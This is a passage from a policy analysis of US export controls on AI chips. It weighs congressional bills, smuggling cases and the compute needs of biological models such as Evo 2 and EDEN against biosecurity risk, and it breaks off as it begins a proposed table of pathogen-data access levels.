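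Akin Gump also explained how unusual the rule was. Since the Cold War, the United States had mostly used export controls on weapons and the particular items needed to make them, in coordination with other countries. In 2022 it acted alone, against one country, and restricted ordinary commercial goods several stages removed from any weapon. Because an H100 is so far removed from a weapon, its seller can't guess from the product what the customer wants it for, as the seller of a missile guidance unit could.

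### Why the buyer's purpose might not matter

A competent team could switch a genomics cluster to training a language model in a day by changing the software and data, without new hardware. How much this matters depends on the size of the cluster. At full rated speed, the Shanghai hospital's 64 H100s could perform about 1.6 × 10^23 operations in 30 days, and would take about five years to reach 10^25, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A cluster of 36,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s could reach that threshold in about a day and a half.

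After delivery, the seller usually can't see what the chips are doing. A buyer who later switches to a prohibited use needs a licence, but BIS can enforce this only if it learns of the switch. The House Select Committee on the CCP quotes a letter by House members about a similar problem with chipmaking machines. According to the letter, American officials need permission from the Chinese authorities to visit a machine, may wait weeks or months for it, and are escorted by Chinese security personnel. Servers are easier to move than these machines, since two people can wheel one out of the room, while some of the machines are the size of a bus. Even an inspector who found all of a hospital's servers in place would learn only that the hospital was analysing genomes on the day of the visit.

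A chip could in principle record the computations it runs, but its owner would have physical control of the machine and plenty of time to tamper with the record. The record would also have to be quite detailed to distinguish training a DNA model from training a language model, because both consist of much the same multiplications and additions.

Supporters also doubt that a civilian buyer in China will stay civilian. In the preamble to the 2022 rule, which Akin Gump quotes, BIS wrote that the Chinese government "expends extensive resources to eliminate barriers" between civilian research and the defence industry. Defenders of the controls on biology instruments make this argument too, but it is stronger for chips. An army that took over a hospital's cytometer could use it only to analyse cells, but it could use the hospital's chips to design aircraft or search intercepted messages. It wouldn't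 need the hospital's research, and would need its cooperation only until it had moved the servers. As with the instruments, though, the argument needs evidence about the particular buyer.

#### Running models as well as training them

A rule about large training runs doesn't cover how the resulting models are used. Once a model is trained, the number of chips limits how many copies a user can run and how long each copy can work on a problem. An intelligence agency that wanted ten thousand copies of a model to search for flaws in foreign software would need many chips even if it trained nothing. Developers also use existing models to write training data for the next ones. These are reasons to count chips instead of training operations, as BIS does in its November rule on foreign data centres.

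The committee reports, however, that Chinese technology companies train their most advanced models on American chips abroad and use Chinese chips at home largely for less demanding inference. They therefore seem to need American hardware most for training. Restricting inference would still limit how much work they could do in total, but Chinese chips are a better substitute for inference than for training.

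The argument is even weaker for biological models. Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight for each letter it reads or writes. A protein model with 100 billion weights, about the size of xTrimoPGLM-100B, would need around 4 × 10^19 operations to write a million proteins of 200 letters each. A single server with eight H100s could do this in about an hour and a half at full rated speed, and probably within days in practice. No laboratory could test a million proteins that quickly, so more chips wouldn't help it much. Inference is a good reason to restrict chips that run general-purpose models on a large scale, but it gives little reason to worry about a hospital designing proteins.

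### What the House committee found

In its 2026 report, published before the November rule, the select committee divided China's sources of computing power into what it can buy and what it "must steal".

Chinese companies could buy weaker chips designed to fall just under the limits, such as Nvidia's L20 and L2, or apply for licensed H200s. The committee cited reports that more than 400,000 H200s could reach Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to licensing records made public later, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. Of these, 150,000 were for Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. Suppliers hadn't sent any of the chips by then, so the approvals show only what American policy allowed.

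Renting chips was easier. The committee describes a reported project in which ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, used Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. The cluster could reach 10^25 operations in a day and a half. Its aggregate TPP would be about 1.3 billion, or 108 times the threshold in the November rule, so a similar arrangement would now need a licence.

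The smuggling cases are the most useful evidence about diversion, because they show what people will do to disguise a buyer:

- In a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, warehouse workers relabelled the chips with an invented brand name and declared them as "adapters". One defendant pleaded guilty.
- Prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, using a property company in Tampa as a front.
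- A co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates face charges over $2.5 billion worth of servers. Prosecutors allege that they used dummy servers and false documents to deceive auditors.

None of the smuggling cases in the report involves a hospital or a biology laboratory. This is only slightly reassuring, because the smugglers had easier covers. A buyer in Malaysia or Thailand usually didn't need a licence at the time, so a front company could pose as a property business and had little reason to claim it was doing cancer research.

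### What the bills would change

The committee recommended several bills, four of which deal directly with AI chips and access to them. Two are close to becoming law. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and a third measure on chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

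| Bill | Main change | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | More congressional control over chip licences; a ban on sending the best chips to China | Cleared for the final defence bill, not yet law |
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips | Cleared for the final defence bill, not yet law |
| Remote Access Security Act | Power for BIS to control use over a network | Passed the House in January, not yet law |
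| SCALE Act | Export limits tied to what China can make itself | Recommended by the committee, not among the measures cleared for the defence bill |

Support for the bills grew in November after reports about a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company. US officials reportedly suspected the executive of working for Chinese intelligence and having a close relationship with Jensen Huang. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over the scandal and returned 11 days later. The White House added provisions on overseas data centres to the AI OVERWATCH Act but did not endorse the bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

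#### Congress reviews the licences

FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that supports the AI OVERWATCH Act, compares the Act's review process to the one for arms sales. The Commerce Department would send each proposed licence to Congress, which would have 30 days to block it by passing a joint resolution. In the version that the sponsors introduced, whether a sale needs this review depends on the type of chip and where the recipient or its ultimate parent is based. BIS could not issue a general licence, which permits a whole class of transactions at once, so it could not cover all Chinese hospitals with a single licence. A sale to the hospital with 64 chips would go through the same review as a sale to Alibaba.

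The final version is apparently stricter for the newest chips, but reports of the drafts differ. Eastland writes that it would block sales of B200-generation chips to China for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on selling or renting out the most advanced chips. The H100 is a generation older, so the ban might not cover the hospital's order.

One provision of the AI OVERWATCH Act fits awkwardly with the argument for the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* says the bill "mandates verifiable safeguards" to keep chips from adversaries' militaries. If nobody can verify how chips are used after a sale, no exporter could honestly meet this condition. But if some safeguards are good enough for selling chips to an internet company, they should also be good enough for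 selling them to a hospital.

#### Rented chips inside the United States

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control access to an item over a network the way it controls exports. The House passed it 369 to 22, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. The summary on Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* page defines remote access as a foreign person using a network connection to access an item under US jurisdiction. This seems to include chips that never leave the country. BIS could then require a licence for the Beijing biotech firm's rental of 500 H100s in Virginia, which the November rule doesn't cover.

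The act wouldn't do this by itself, because BIS would still have to write the rule. The act would also give BIS's existing rule a firmer legal basis. As WilmerHale points out, BIS had campaigned for the act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. If the Senate doesn't pass the bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January, its sponsors will have to start again.

#### Limits that follow Chinese production

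Under the SCALE Act, as the select committee describes it, China could import an advanced American chip only once it was producing an equivalent at large scale. The limit would rise as Chinese factories improved. This makes sense if the aim is to avoid filling gaps in China's supply, but it means a Chinese hospital could buy an American chip only after a Chinese equivalent had made it less necessary.

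Applying the test would also be difficult. The committee considers Huawei's Ascend 910C roughly comparable to the H100, and cites an American estimate that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. IDC counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Whether those shipments amount to a large-scale equivalent depends on which chips IDC counted and how good they were.

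#### Tracking a chip's location

Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would require exported AI chips to have a way to show their location. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association calling such mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That objection is somewhat weaker now that Nvidia, as Eastland reports, will require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its software for tracking the location of processors.

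Tracking the chips' location would help against a front company in Tampa, since it would show them in a country where they weren't allowed, but it wouldn't reveal that a hospital in Shanghai had begun training a language model on site.

### A joint genomics project

Suppose a hospital in Boston and a cancer institute in Shanghai want to build a model that predicts which mutations cause disease. Leaving aside separate limits on sharing patients' data, they could buy chips for Shanghai, let the Shanghai researchers log in to a cluster in Boston, or have the Boston team do all the training and send the finished weights to Shanghai.

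The first arrangement already needs a licence, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would make getting one slower and less certain. The second generally needs no licence today, but the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require one. None of the four bills, as their supporters describe them, would stop the third. The project could go ahead, though it would be less convenient for the partners, and the Shanghai team would have to trust its colleagues to run the experiments it wanted.

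Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed something much broader in January 2025. He said his bill would ban trade in AI technology between the United States and China in both directions, American investment in Chinese AI, and AI research in China or with Chinese companies. It is not among the three chip measures cleared for the defence bill. Under such a ban, sending the finished weights to Shanghai would probably be illegal, and so might the collaboration itself, even if the model were small enough to train on a laptop. Because the bill would stop the project regardless of how much computing power it used, someone who worries only about large clusters has no reason to support it, though it is sometimes treated as the strictest kind of chip control.

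### Whether an exemption for biology would leak

Critics of a blanket rule can point out that it is possible to exempt particular uses, because BIS has already done so for recommender systems. They also object that a blanket rule gives up medical benefits, though nobody has measured how large these are. Sullivan himself expected advances in science and technology to produce "game-changers in health and medicine".

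Supporters reply that smugglers could use any exemption to divert chips. If hospitals could buy chips freely, they argue, smugglers would set up fake hospitals to get them. The cases in the committee's report make this believable, and smugglers would be more tempted to try it as Congress and BIS closed the easier routes through Southeast Asia. The recommender exemption doesn't yet prove supporters wrong, because it is only a few weeks old and nobody knows whether companies will abuse it.

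The reply seems right for large sales of hardware but much weaker for small ones. A genomics institute that received 10,000 H100s could turn them into a serious language-model cluster overnight, and American officials might never know. Someone who diverted the hospital's 64 chips would gain very little, and would need a hundred such hospitals to assemble 6,400 chips, enough to reach 10^25 operations in under three weeks at full rated speed. BIS could deal with this by capping the total for all medical buyers as well as the number for each one, and the tracking in the Chip Security Act would help reveal whether chips from many hospitals had ended up in one place. The risk also looks small beside the one the Commerce Department accepted when it approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, enough to equip more than 2,300 hospitals with 64 each.

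The former congressman writing in Townhall also urges caution because restrictions can drive buyers to foreign suppliers. In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. Hospitals that can't get any American chips will likewise buy from Huawei if they can, as Beijing already wants them to. Washington would then have no way to attach conditions to those chips, as an exporter can with a licensed chip.

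An exemption would be hardest to misuse if the customer never controlled the machine. A company could run a protein-structure program in its own data centre, accept sequences from Chinese hospitals and return only the predicted structures. The hospitals couldn't train a language model on it because they couldn't load their own code. Such a service wouldn't suit researchers who need to build new models, and its operator would have to screen for dangerous sequences. For customers who only want to use existing models, though, it would remove most of the difficulty of verifying what the computing power is used for, which is the main reason for refusing an exemption.

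## How much computing power biological AI models need

An exemption for hospitals and genomics institutes matters most if they need a lot of chips. A laboratory that needs only a few dozen will rarely, on its own, come near the limit of 12,000,000 TPP on foreign data centres. Most biological models in 2026 are far too small for that limit to matter, but the largest are already close to it. How much the limit will matter therefore depends largely on whether biologists gain enough from bigger models to keep building them.

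### Estimating a training run

Many developers don't publish the total compute of their training runs, so outsiders have to work it out. For models that read sequences of text, DNA or protein, a simple formula usually gets close:

training compute = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens processed

Training takes about 6 operations per weight for each token, according to Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation*. Making a prediction takes about two, and working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40.3 billion weights and processed 9.3 trillion letters of DNA in training. Multiplying those two numbers together and then by 6 gives 2.25 × 10^24 operations, the same total that Brixi, Durrant and colleagues give in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*.

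The formula can also help check companies' claims. Basecamp Research, a London company that designs gene therapies, announced in January 2026 that training its largest EDEN model had taken 1.95 × 10^24 operations. *Designing AI-programmable therapeutics with the EDEN family of foundation models* (Munsamy, Ayres and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model has 28 billion weights and was trained on 9.7 trillion letters of DNA. From those figures, the formula gives about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, which is close enough because it leaves out some of the work. Basecamp's comparison of EDEN with "GPT-4 class models" is harder to accept, because Llama 3.1 405B, a language model of roughly that class that Meta released in 2024, took about 19 times as much compute.

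If a developer doesn't disclose the size of a model or of its training data, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' rated speed and their utilisation (the share of that speed they reach in practice). This can give a different result from the formula based on model and data size. For DNABERT, an early DNA model, the formula gives 8.1 × 10^19 operations and the hardware method gives 1.4 × 10^20. Epoch AI expects its most confident estimates to be right within a factor of three, and its most speculative ones within a factor of 31.

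### What 758 H100s can train

As National Law Review calculated, 758 H100s are just enough to exceed the limit. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30 to 50 per cent. At 40 per cent of the H100's rated 16-bit speed, the cluster's daily output is:

758 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10^22 operations

It would therefore reach 10^23 operations in about 4 days, 10^24 in about 39 days, 10^25 in just over a year and 10^26 in more than 10 years.

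The table below puts individual models on this scale. In 2026 Biohub, an American research organisation, released the weights of the protein model documented in *ESMC-6B-hf*. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the largest known training run in a July 2026 summary by Epoch AI. Newer general-purpose models may have used more computing power.

| Model | Type | Training compute | Source of estimate | Time on 758 H100s |
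|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold | Protein structure | 3.7 × 10^20 at most | Moulange and colleagues, 2023 | 21 minutes |
| AlphaFold 3 | Molecular structure | Roughly 10^23 | Inferred from Epoch AI | About 4 days |
| ESMC-6B | Protein | 2.37 × 10^23 | Biohub, 2026 | 9 days |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Protein | 6 × 10^23 | Epoch AI, 2024 | 23 days |
| ESM3 98B | Protein | 1.07 × 10^24 | Brixi and colleagues, 2025 | 41 days |
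| EDEN 28B | DNA | 1.95 × 10^24 | Basecamp Research, 2026 | 75 days |
| Evo 2 40B | DNA | 2.25 × 10^24 | Brixi and colleagues, 2025 | 87 days |
| DeepSeek V3 | General-purpose | 3.28 × 10^24 | Brixi and colleagues, 2025 | 127 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | General-purpose | 3.64 × 10^25 | Brixi and colleagues, 2025 | 3.8 years |
| Grok 4 | General-purpose | About 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, 2026 | 53 years |

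The training compute figure for AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's program for predicting how proteins, DNA and drug molecules fit together, is only a rough inference. Epoch AI found that the top protein language models use about ten times as much training compute as the top specialised models, such as AlphaFold. A tenth of the total for ESM3, a protein language model, is about 10^23 operations, and AlphaFold 3 may well have used less.

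A customer with 757 H100s, the most the limit allows, could train any biological model in the table. Training Evo 2 would take less than three hours longer than with 758. A company willing to wait three months can therefore stay within the limit, provided that other Chinese customers haven't used up the data centre's allowance and that the company doesn't take up more than half of the site.

The table includes DeepSeek V3 because it shows how hard it is to separate biological models from other AI by training compute. It is a capable general-purpose model, yet training it took only about one and a half times as much compute as training Evo 2. A limit that leaves room for the largest DNA models also leaves room for a good language model, as people who want to restrict chips regardless of their use would expect. Grok 4 is much easier to separate because training it took over 200 times as much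 compute as training Evo 2.

#### How far the times could be off

Training Evo 2 on 758 H100s would take 116 days at 30 per cent utilisation and 69 days at 50 per cent. Biologists may achieve lower utilisation than either. The 768 A100s that trained xTrimoPGLM-100B could have performed about 3.4 × 10^24 operations at full rated speed between 18 January and 30 June 2023. Epoch AI's estimate of the computing used to train the model implies a utilisation of about 18 per cent, perhaps because the chips were idle or doing other work for part of the time. At that rate, the 758 H100s would need more than six months to train Evo 2.

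The times may also be overestimates, since a developer who can use 8-bit numbers for most of the arithmetic might nearly halve them. Switching to newer chips makes less difference, because fewer of them fit under the limit.

The times in the table also cover only a single successful run. Developers usually train smaller versions first to see what works. Brixi and colleagues tried several mixtures of training data for Evo 2 and had to develop a new architecture. A team doing this kind of research wants answers in days, so a limit on speed probably hurts it more than the table suggests.

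### Most biologists work with much smaller models

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (2026) covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Most have between tens of millions and a few billion weights. Only a small share have compute estimates, and these range from 10^17 operations, which a single H100 could perform in about four minutes, to around 10^24. Universities developed the vast majority of the models.

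Genomic models are mostly small as well. *GENEB* (2026) compares 40 of them, and the two largest have seven billion weights each, about a sixth as many as Evo 2. One of the smaller ones, GROVER, has 87 million weights and was trained only on human DNA.

Many biologists fine-tune an existing model instead of training one from scratch, which means they train it a little more on data for a particular task. About a fifth of the models in Epoch AI's survey were made this way. The most popular starting point is ESM-2, a family of protein models from Meta, which 58 of them use. If a laboratory fine-tuned a version of ESM-2 with 650 million weights on 100,000 proteins of 300 amino acids each, one pass through the data would take about 1.2 × 10^17 operations, or five minutes on one H100 at 40 per cent utilisation. A hundred passes would take about eight hours.

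These numbers support Moulange and colleagues' view that compute thresholds are impractical for most biological tools. They also support the case for controls on biology itself, since chip controls would miss nearly all of these models. They count against the expectation that a limit on large clusters would slow biology down in general.

Epoch AI's survey relies on published papers, and Epoch AI says it has limited insight into what drug companies build for themselves. Drug companies have more money than universities and less reason to publish, so the largest private models could be bigger than any in the table.

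Biologists also use general-purpose models, which do require enormous clusters to train. Epoch AI reported in *Data Insights* in October 2026 that 17 per cent of biology preprints acknowledge using large language models, nearly as many as acknowledge using specialised tools such as AlphaFold. Controls that hold back a country's language models could therefore hold back its biologists too, unless they can use models developed elsewhere.

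### Whether larger protein models are better

If small models work as well as large ones, biologists have little reason to want large clusters. The evidence on whether they do depends a lot on how researchers measure performance.

One measure of a protein model's performance is perplexity, which is roughly the number of amino acids it has left to choose from when it predicts the next or missing one in a sequence. Proteins consist of 20 kinds of amino acid, so a model that guesses at random scores 20 and a perfect one scores 1. In *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?*, Serrano, Ciudad and Molina (2024) trained a model with 35 million weights in a single pass over a reduced data set. Its perplexity was comparable to that of the largest ESM-2, which has 15 billion weights, and of xTrimoPGLM-100B, which has nearly 3,000 times as many weights as their model. They also found that increasing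 model size brought diminishing returns and that the training loss plateaued.

This result doesn't show that the money spent on the larger models was wasted. Perplexities are hard to compare between models trained on different data or for different prediction tasks. Two models with the same perplexity can also differ in how useful they are to a biologist.

*A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) gives a much more optimistic view of scale. It reports that loss in protein models follows a power law, as it does in language models, and that even protein models trained far past the point considered optimal for language still look undertrained. This can be reconciled with Serrano and colleagues' result, because a model with too many weights for its training data is both oversized and undertrained. The disagreement is over how much correcting that imbalance would improve a protein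 model.

A more practical test compares a model's ranking of how badly mutations will damage a protein with laboratory measurements. ProteinGym, a standard collection of such experiments, scores the match as a rank correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. *RITA* (2022) describes a family of protein models tested on 87 of these experiments. The average score rose from 0.330 for the smallest model to 0.387 for the largest, but each increase in size added less than the one before. The largest RITA model beat ESM-1v, an earlier general protein model, but scored below specialised models, the best of which reached 0.451.

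Results on protein structure favour scale more clearly. When a protein folds, amino acids that are far apart in the sequence can end up touching. Researchers can test how much a model has learned about these contacts without being shown any structures. According to *ESM Cambrian*, EvolutionaryScale's announcement of its own ESMC models, this knowledge improves predictably with training compute over several orders of magnitude. *A world model of protein biology*, Biohub's page for its later release of the same models, describes a similar pattern and says that ESMC improves on ESM-2 at this task. Alex Rives, who led the ESM work and is now Biohub's head of science, discussed the case for scaling in *ESM*, an interview with Latent Space. The interview's title refers to the "bitter lesson", the idea that general methods with plenty of compute tend to beat methods built on expert knowledge.

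These claims come from the models' developers, who stand to gain from them. Their own products also show that performance doesn't depend on scale alone. Training ESMC-6B took less than a quarter of the compute used to train ESM3, yet Biohub calls ESMC-6B state of the art and chose it as the base for ESMFold2, its program for predicting protein structures.

More compute probably helps a protein model learn more about structure, but it is less clear how much this helps with the tasks biologists care about. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) notes that there was no comprehensive study of how predictions of protein fitness improve with more data. It also cites an analysis of ordinary language models in which performance improved predictably with scale on only 39 per cent of 46 tasks. Protein models may behave differently, but this result is a good reason not to assume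 that a model with a lower loss will help design better drugs.

### Whether larger DNA models are better

The evidence for scaling is somewhat stronger for DNA. *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models*, which describes the methods behind EDEN, reports that performance followed a predictable power law as model size and data grew about a thousandfold. Metagenomic DNA comes from whole communities of microbes, such as those in a soil sample.

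Brixi and colleagues trained Evo 2 in several sizes and found that the largest had some advantages. The version with 40 billion weights was more sensitive to deletions in two types of small regulatory RNA than the version with 7 billion, and its scores tracked RNA decay rates more closely. But it was also trained on almost four times as much data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

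The improvement from Evo 1 to Evo 2 was bigger. Brixi and colleagues gave both models the start of the genome of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with very few genes, and had them write the rest. Nearly 70 per cent of the genes that Evo 2 wrote resembled known protein families, compared with 18 per cent for Evo 1. Training Evo 2 took about 180 times as much compute, but the data and architecture had changed too. Resembling a known protein family also doesn't show that a gene would work in a living cell.

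Munsamy and colleagues tested EDEN's designs in the laboratory. They used the model to design enzymes that insert DNA at chosen places in the human genome, and half of the enzymes they tested in human cells were active. They also tested a small batch of antimicrobial peptides, short molecules that kill bacteria, and 97 per cent were active. The results are impressive, but without the same tests on a smaller model, nobody can tell how much of the success is due to the 10^24 operations.

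Some researchers doubt that training on large amounts of DNA helps as much as people assume. *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics* (2026) cites a conference paper from the same year titled "Pretraining does not promise performance".

#### Data as the bottleneck

Evo 2 also shows that more compute doesn't make up for lacking the right data. When Brixi and colleagues trained on raw genomes of complex organisms, which are mostly DNA that doesn't code for proteins, the model performed poorly, so they concentrated on the regions in and around genes. They also left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. The finished model's scores for proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements, even though it was trained with more compute than any other biological model in the table.

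Epoch AI similarly concludes in its 2026 survey that compute "does not appear to be the primary bottleneck" for biological AI, and that data availability and quality seem to matter more. That favours controls on biological data and the machines that produce it.

Chips could still become the bottleneck for a laboratory with much more good data. In March 2026 Basecamp Research (2026) announced a plan to collect DNA from more than 100 million new species and expand known genetic diversity a hundredfold, in less than two years. The schedule may be optimistic, because the company needs investors and partners. If it trained a model the size of EDEN on ten times as many DNA letters, the run would take about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, or more than a year and a half on 758 H100s.

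### Running models and screening designs

Using a trained model takes much less computing power than training it. Munsamy and colleagues used EDEN to generate a synthetic microbiome, a collection of more than 94,000 partial genomes from imaginary gut-like communities, totalling on the order of a billion DNA letters. Generating a billion letters takes about 5.6 × 10^19 operations, which one server with eight H100s could do in about five hours at 40 per cent utilisation. Generation is usually less efficient than training, but even at a tenth of that speed it would take about two days.

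Biologists can also improve a design by using more compute to generate it. Brixi and colleagues wanted DNA that would be open, meaning accessible to the cell's machinery, in some places and closed in others. Evo 2 generated many alternatives for the next 128 letters, two other models predicted how open each would be, and the search kept the two best before continuing. With 30 or more alternatives at each step, the designs reached a score of about 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each doubling of compute raised the score by about the same amount. But the models that scored the final designs had also guided the search, so a design that scores well might not work in a cell.

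An ordinary laboratory can afford the search. The stretch of mouse DNA in the experiment was about 71,500 letters long. If the largest Evo 2 model generates 60 letters for each one kept, a design takes about 3.5 × 10^17 operations, not counting the two grading models. A single H100 would need about 10 hours even at 1 per cent of its rated speed.

Checking a very large number of designs with a structure predictor takes a lot of computing power. If each check takes one minute on an H100 (the real time depends on the program and the size of the protein), a million checks take 694 chip-days. A cluster of 758 H100s would finish in 22 hours, and a hospital with 64 would need 11 days. Ten million checks would take the hospital three and a half months, which is probably too slow for a drug company with competitors. Screening therefore gives biologists a reason to want a few hundred chips even if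 they never train a large model.

However, a limit on large clusters only weakly restricts screening. Each design is a separate job, so a company can divide the work among several small providers or run it on older chips. Training is harder to divide because the chips have to keep exchanging results. The controls therefore affect screening mainly where they cover even a single chip, as they do for buyers in China.

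### How big the clusters are

Basecamp trained EDEN on 1,008 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. If they were H100s or H200s, their aggregate TPP was about 16 million, a third more than the limit. The same cluster in Malaysia would now need a licence if a Beijing company rented it. The company could still train the model under the limit with 757 chips, but at 40 per cent utilisation this would take about 75 days instead of 57.

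Other large biology projects, including xTrimoPGLM-100B, have worked on a similar scale. Brixi and colleagues measured the speed of Evo 2's architecture on 1,024 chips. By contrast, the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knew of in July 2026 had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, nearly 700 times as many chips as Basecamp used.

BIS therefore has room to raise the limit if it wants to avoid restricting biology. At ten times the current limit, a customer could train Evo 2 in about nine days but would still need more than five years to train Grok 4. That should appeal to people who want to restrict only the largest training runs, but the customer could also train a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B in under five months, or DeepSeek V3 in about two weeks.

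### How fast biological models are growing

Training compute for biological sequence models is no longer growing by the eight to ten times a year that Epoch AI once estimated. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, a 2025 Epoch AI update by Villalobos and Atanasov, describes rapid growth from 2017 to 2021 and then a relative slowdown. Epoch AI's later analysis puts growth at 3.7 times a year since May 2021 for the largest protein language models (with a range of 2.0 to 6.0), and 2.2 times a year since May 2022 for the largest specialised ones (1.1 to 7.4). The ranges are wide because each trend rests on fewer than 20 models. Training compute for frontier language models has been growing about five times a year, so biological models seem to be falling further behind.

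Growth in computing power for the largest models may have slowed even more. If the record grew 3.7-fold a year from Evo 2's release in February 2025, it would reach about 2.5 × 10^25 operations in December 2026. But EDEN, the largest 2026 biological model in the table, took slightly fewer operations than Evo 2. Two models are weak evidence for a plateau, and a single large project by a drug company could end it.

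How much growth it would take to bring biology under the controls depends on how long developers are willing to wait. If they accept a run of 90 days, 757 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation give them about 2.3 × 10^24 operations, which is almost exactly what Evo 2 needed. Any further growth would push the largest DNA models over the limit. Smaller models have more room:

| Starting point | Yearly growth to reach the limit in two years | Yearly growth to reach it in five years |
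|---|---|---|
| ESMC-6B (2.37 × 10^23) | 3.1 times | 1.6 times |
| A model trained with 10^22 operations | 15 times | 3.0 times |
| RoseTTAFold (3.7 × 10^20) | 79 times | 5.8 times |

If their use of computing power grows 3.7-fold a year, models like ESMC-6B would reach the limit within two years, and those that now take 10^22 operations would reach it in about four. Tools as small as RoseTTAFold would take about 11 years at the 2.2-fold annual growth of specialised models. These times are probably too short, because Epoch AI's growth rates describe the largest models of each period, and an ordinary university group may not have the money to keep up. Epoch AI estimates that a run of 10^24 operations already costs millions of dollars.

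All of this assumes that BIS leaves the limit at 12,000,000 TPP. If BIS raised the limit fivefold every year to keep pace with frontier language models, biological models would have to grow more than fivefold a year to catch up, and neither of Epoch AI's central estimates is that high.

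## Whether computing power tracks biological risk

A limit on computing power protects people from dangerous biological models only if models above the limit are more dangerous than those below it. That is doubtful for models of DNA and proteins, because the data a model learns from seem to matter at least as much as the amount of training. Computing power is a better guide to the risk from general-purpose models, which tend to know more biology as their other abilities improve.

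The two kinds of model also worry people for different reasons. In her testimony to a House subcommittee, *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* (2025), Pannu explained that general-purpose models could make more people capable of an attack by giving them knowledge they lack. Biological models are mostly tools for experts, and the fear is that they will raise the "ceiling of harm", for example by helping someone design a virus that evades vaccines. A compute threshold might track only one of these dangers.

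### Leaving viruses out of the training data

The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 removed some viral data before training, which makes a model less useful for designing dangerous viruses. They left out viral proteins for ESM3 and, for Evo 2, the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

Both models did badly on the kinds of data left out of their training. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exclusion noticeably reduced ESM3's performance on virus-related benchmarks. Evo 2's scores for human viral proteins bore no relation to laboratory measurements, and the model did no better than chance on certain tasks with eukaryotic viruses, as ScienceBlog reports. When researchers prompted it to write sequences for viruses that infect humans, it produced only random DNA, according to Progress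 Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*.

A regulator relying on the compute threshold in President Biden's executive order would have given Evo 2 the highest priority, even though the model was close to useless for the viruses that most worry biosecurity experts. Its developers had left data on those viruses out of its training. The regulator would have ignored a model trained on that data with 10^21 operations, because it would have fallen below the threshold.

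These results show that a model needs the right data, but not that compute stops mattering once it has them. A large model might learn much more from the same viral data than a small one. To find out, researchers would have to train models of several sizes with and without the data, and Bloomfield and colleagues call for systematic tests of this kind. Excluding data is also not a lasting safeguard once a developer has published a model's weights, because others can restore some of the missing ability with further training.

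### Working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria

Evo models do much better on bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, which the exclusion did not cover. A team that included several of Evo 2's developers used Evo models to design complete bacteriophage genomes, then built them in the laboratory. Sixteen of the designs replicated and suppressed the target bacteria without harming unrelated strains. ScienceBlog reports a success rate of about 5.6 per cent, which implies the team tested around 285 designs.

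*AI Generates Viral Genomes*, an account of the work from DeepLearning.AI, reports that many of the working viruses counted as new species because their genomes were no more than 95 per cent identical to those of their nearest natural relatives. In direct competition, one of them also multiplied faster than ΦX174, a natural bacteriophage.

Models from one family wrote working genomes for bacteriophages but random letters for another kind of virus. Training compute can't explain the difference, because the largest model in the family, Evo 2, failed at the second task. The training data probably explain much of it, though bacteriophages are also simpler to work with. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that biology inside cells and whole organisms is complex and noisy, which makes it hard to predict from a genome alone how a virus will spread or how severe a disease it will cause.

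Pannu calls the bacteriophage work an important proof of concept for how people will use AI to design pathogens. But about 94 per cent of the designs didn't work, and the team had to make and test them to find the ones that did. Skilled laboratory staff and synthetic DNA were therefore bigger constraints than chips.

### A proposal to restrict new pathogen data

If data determine what a model can do with viruses, a government could restrict the data instead of the chips. Bloomfield and colleagues, who had already presented their work at an AI conference by December 2025, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) for this purpose:

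| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
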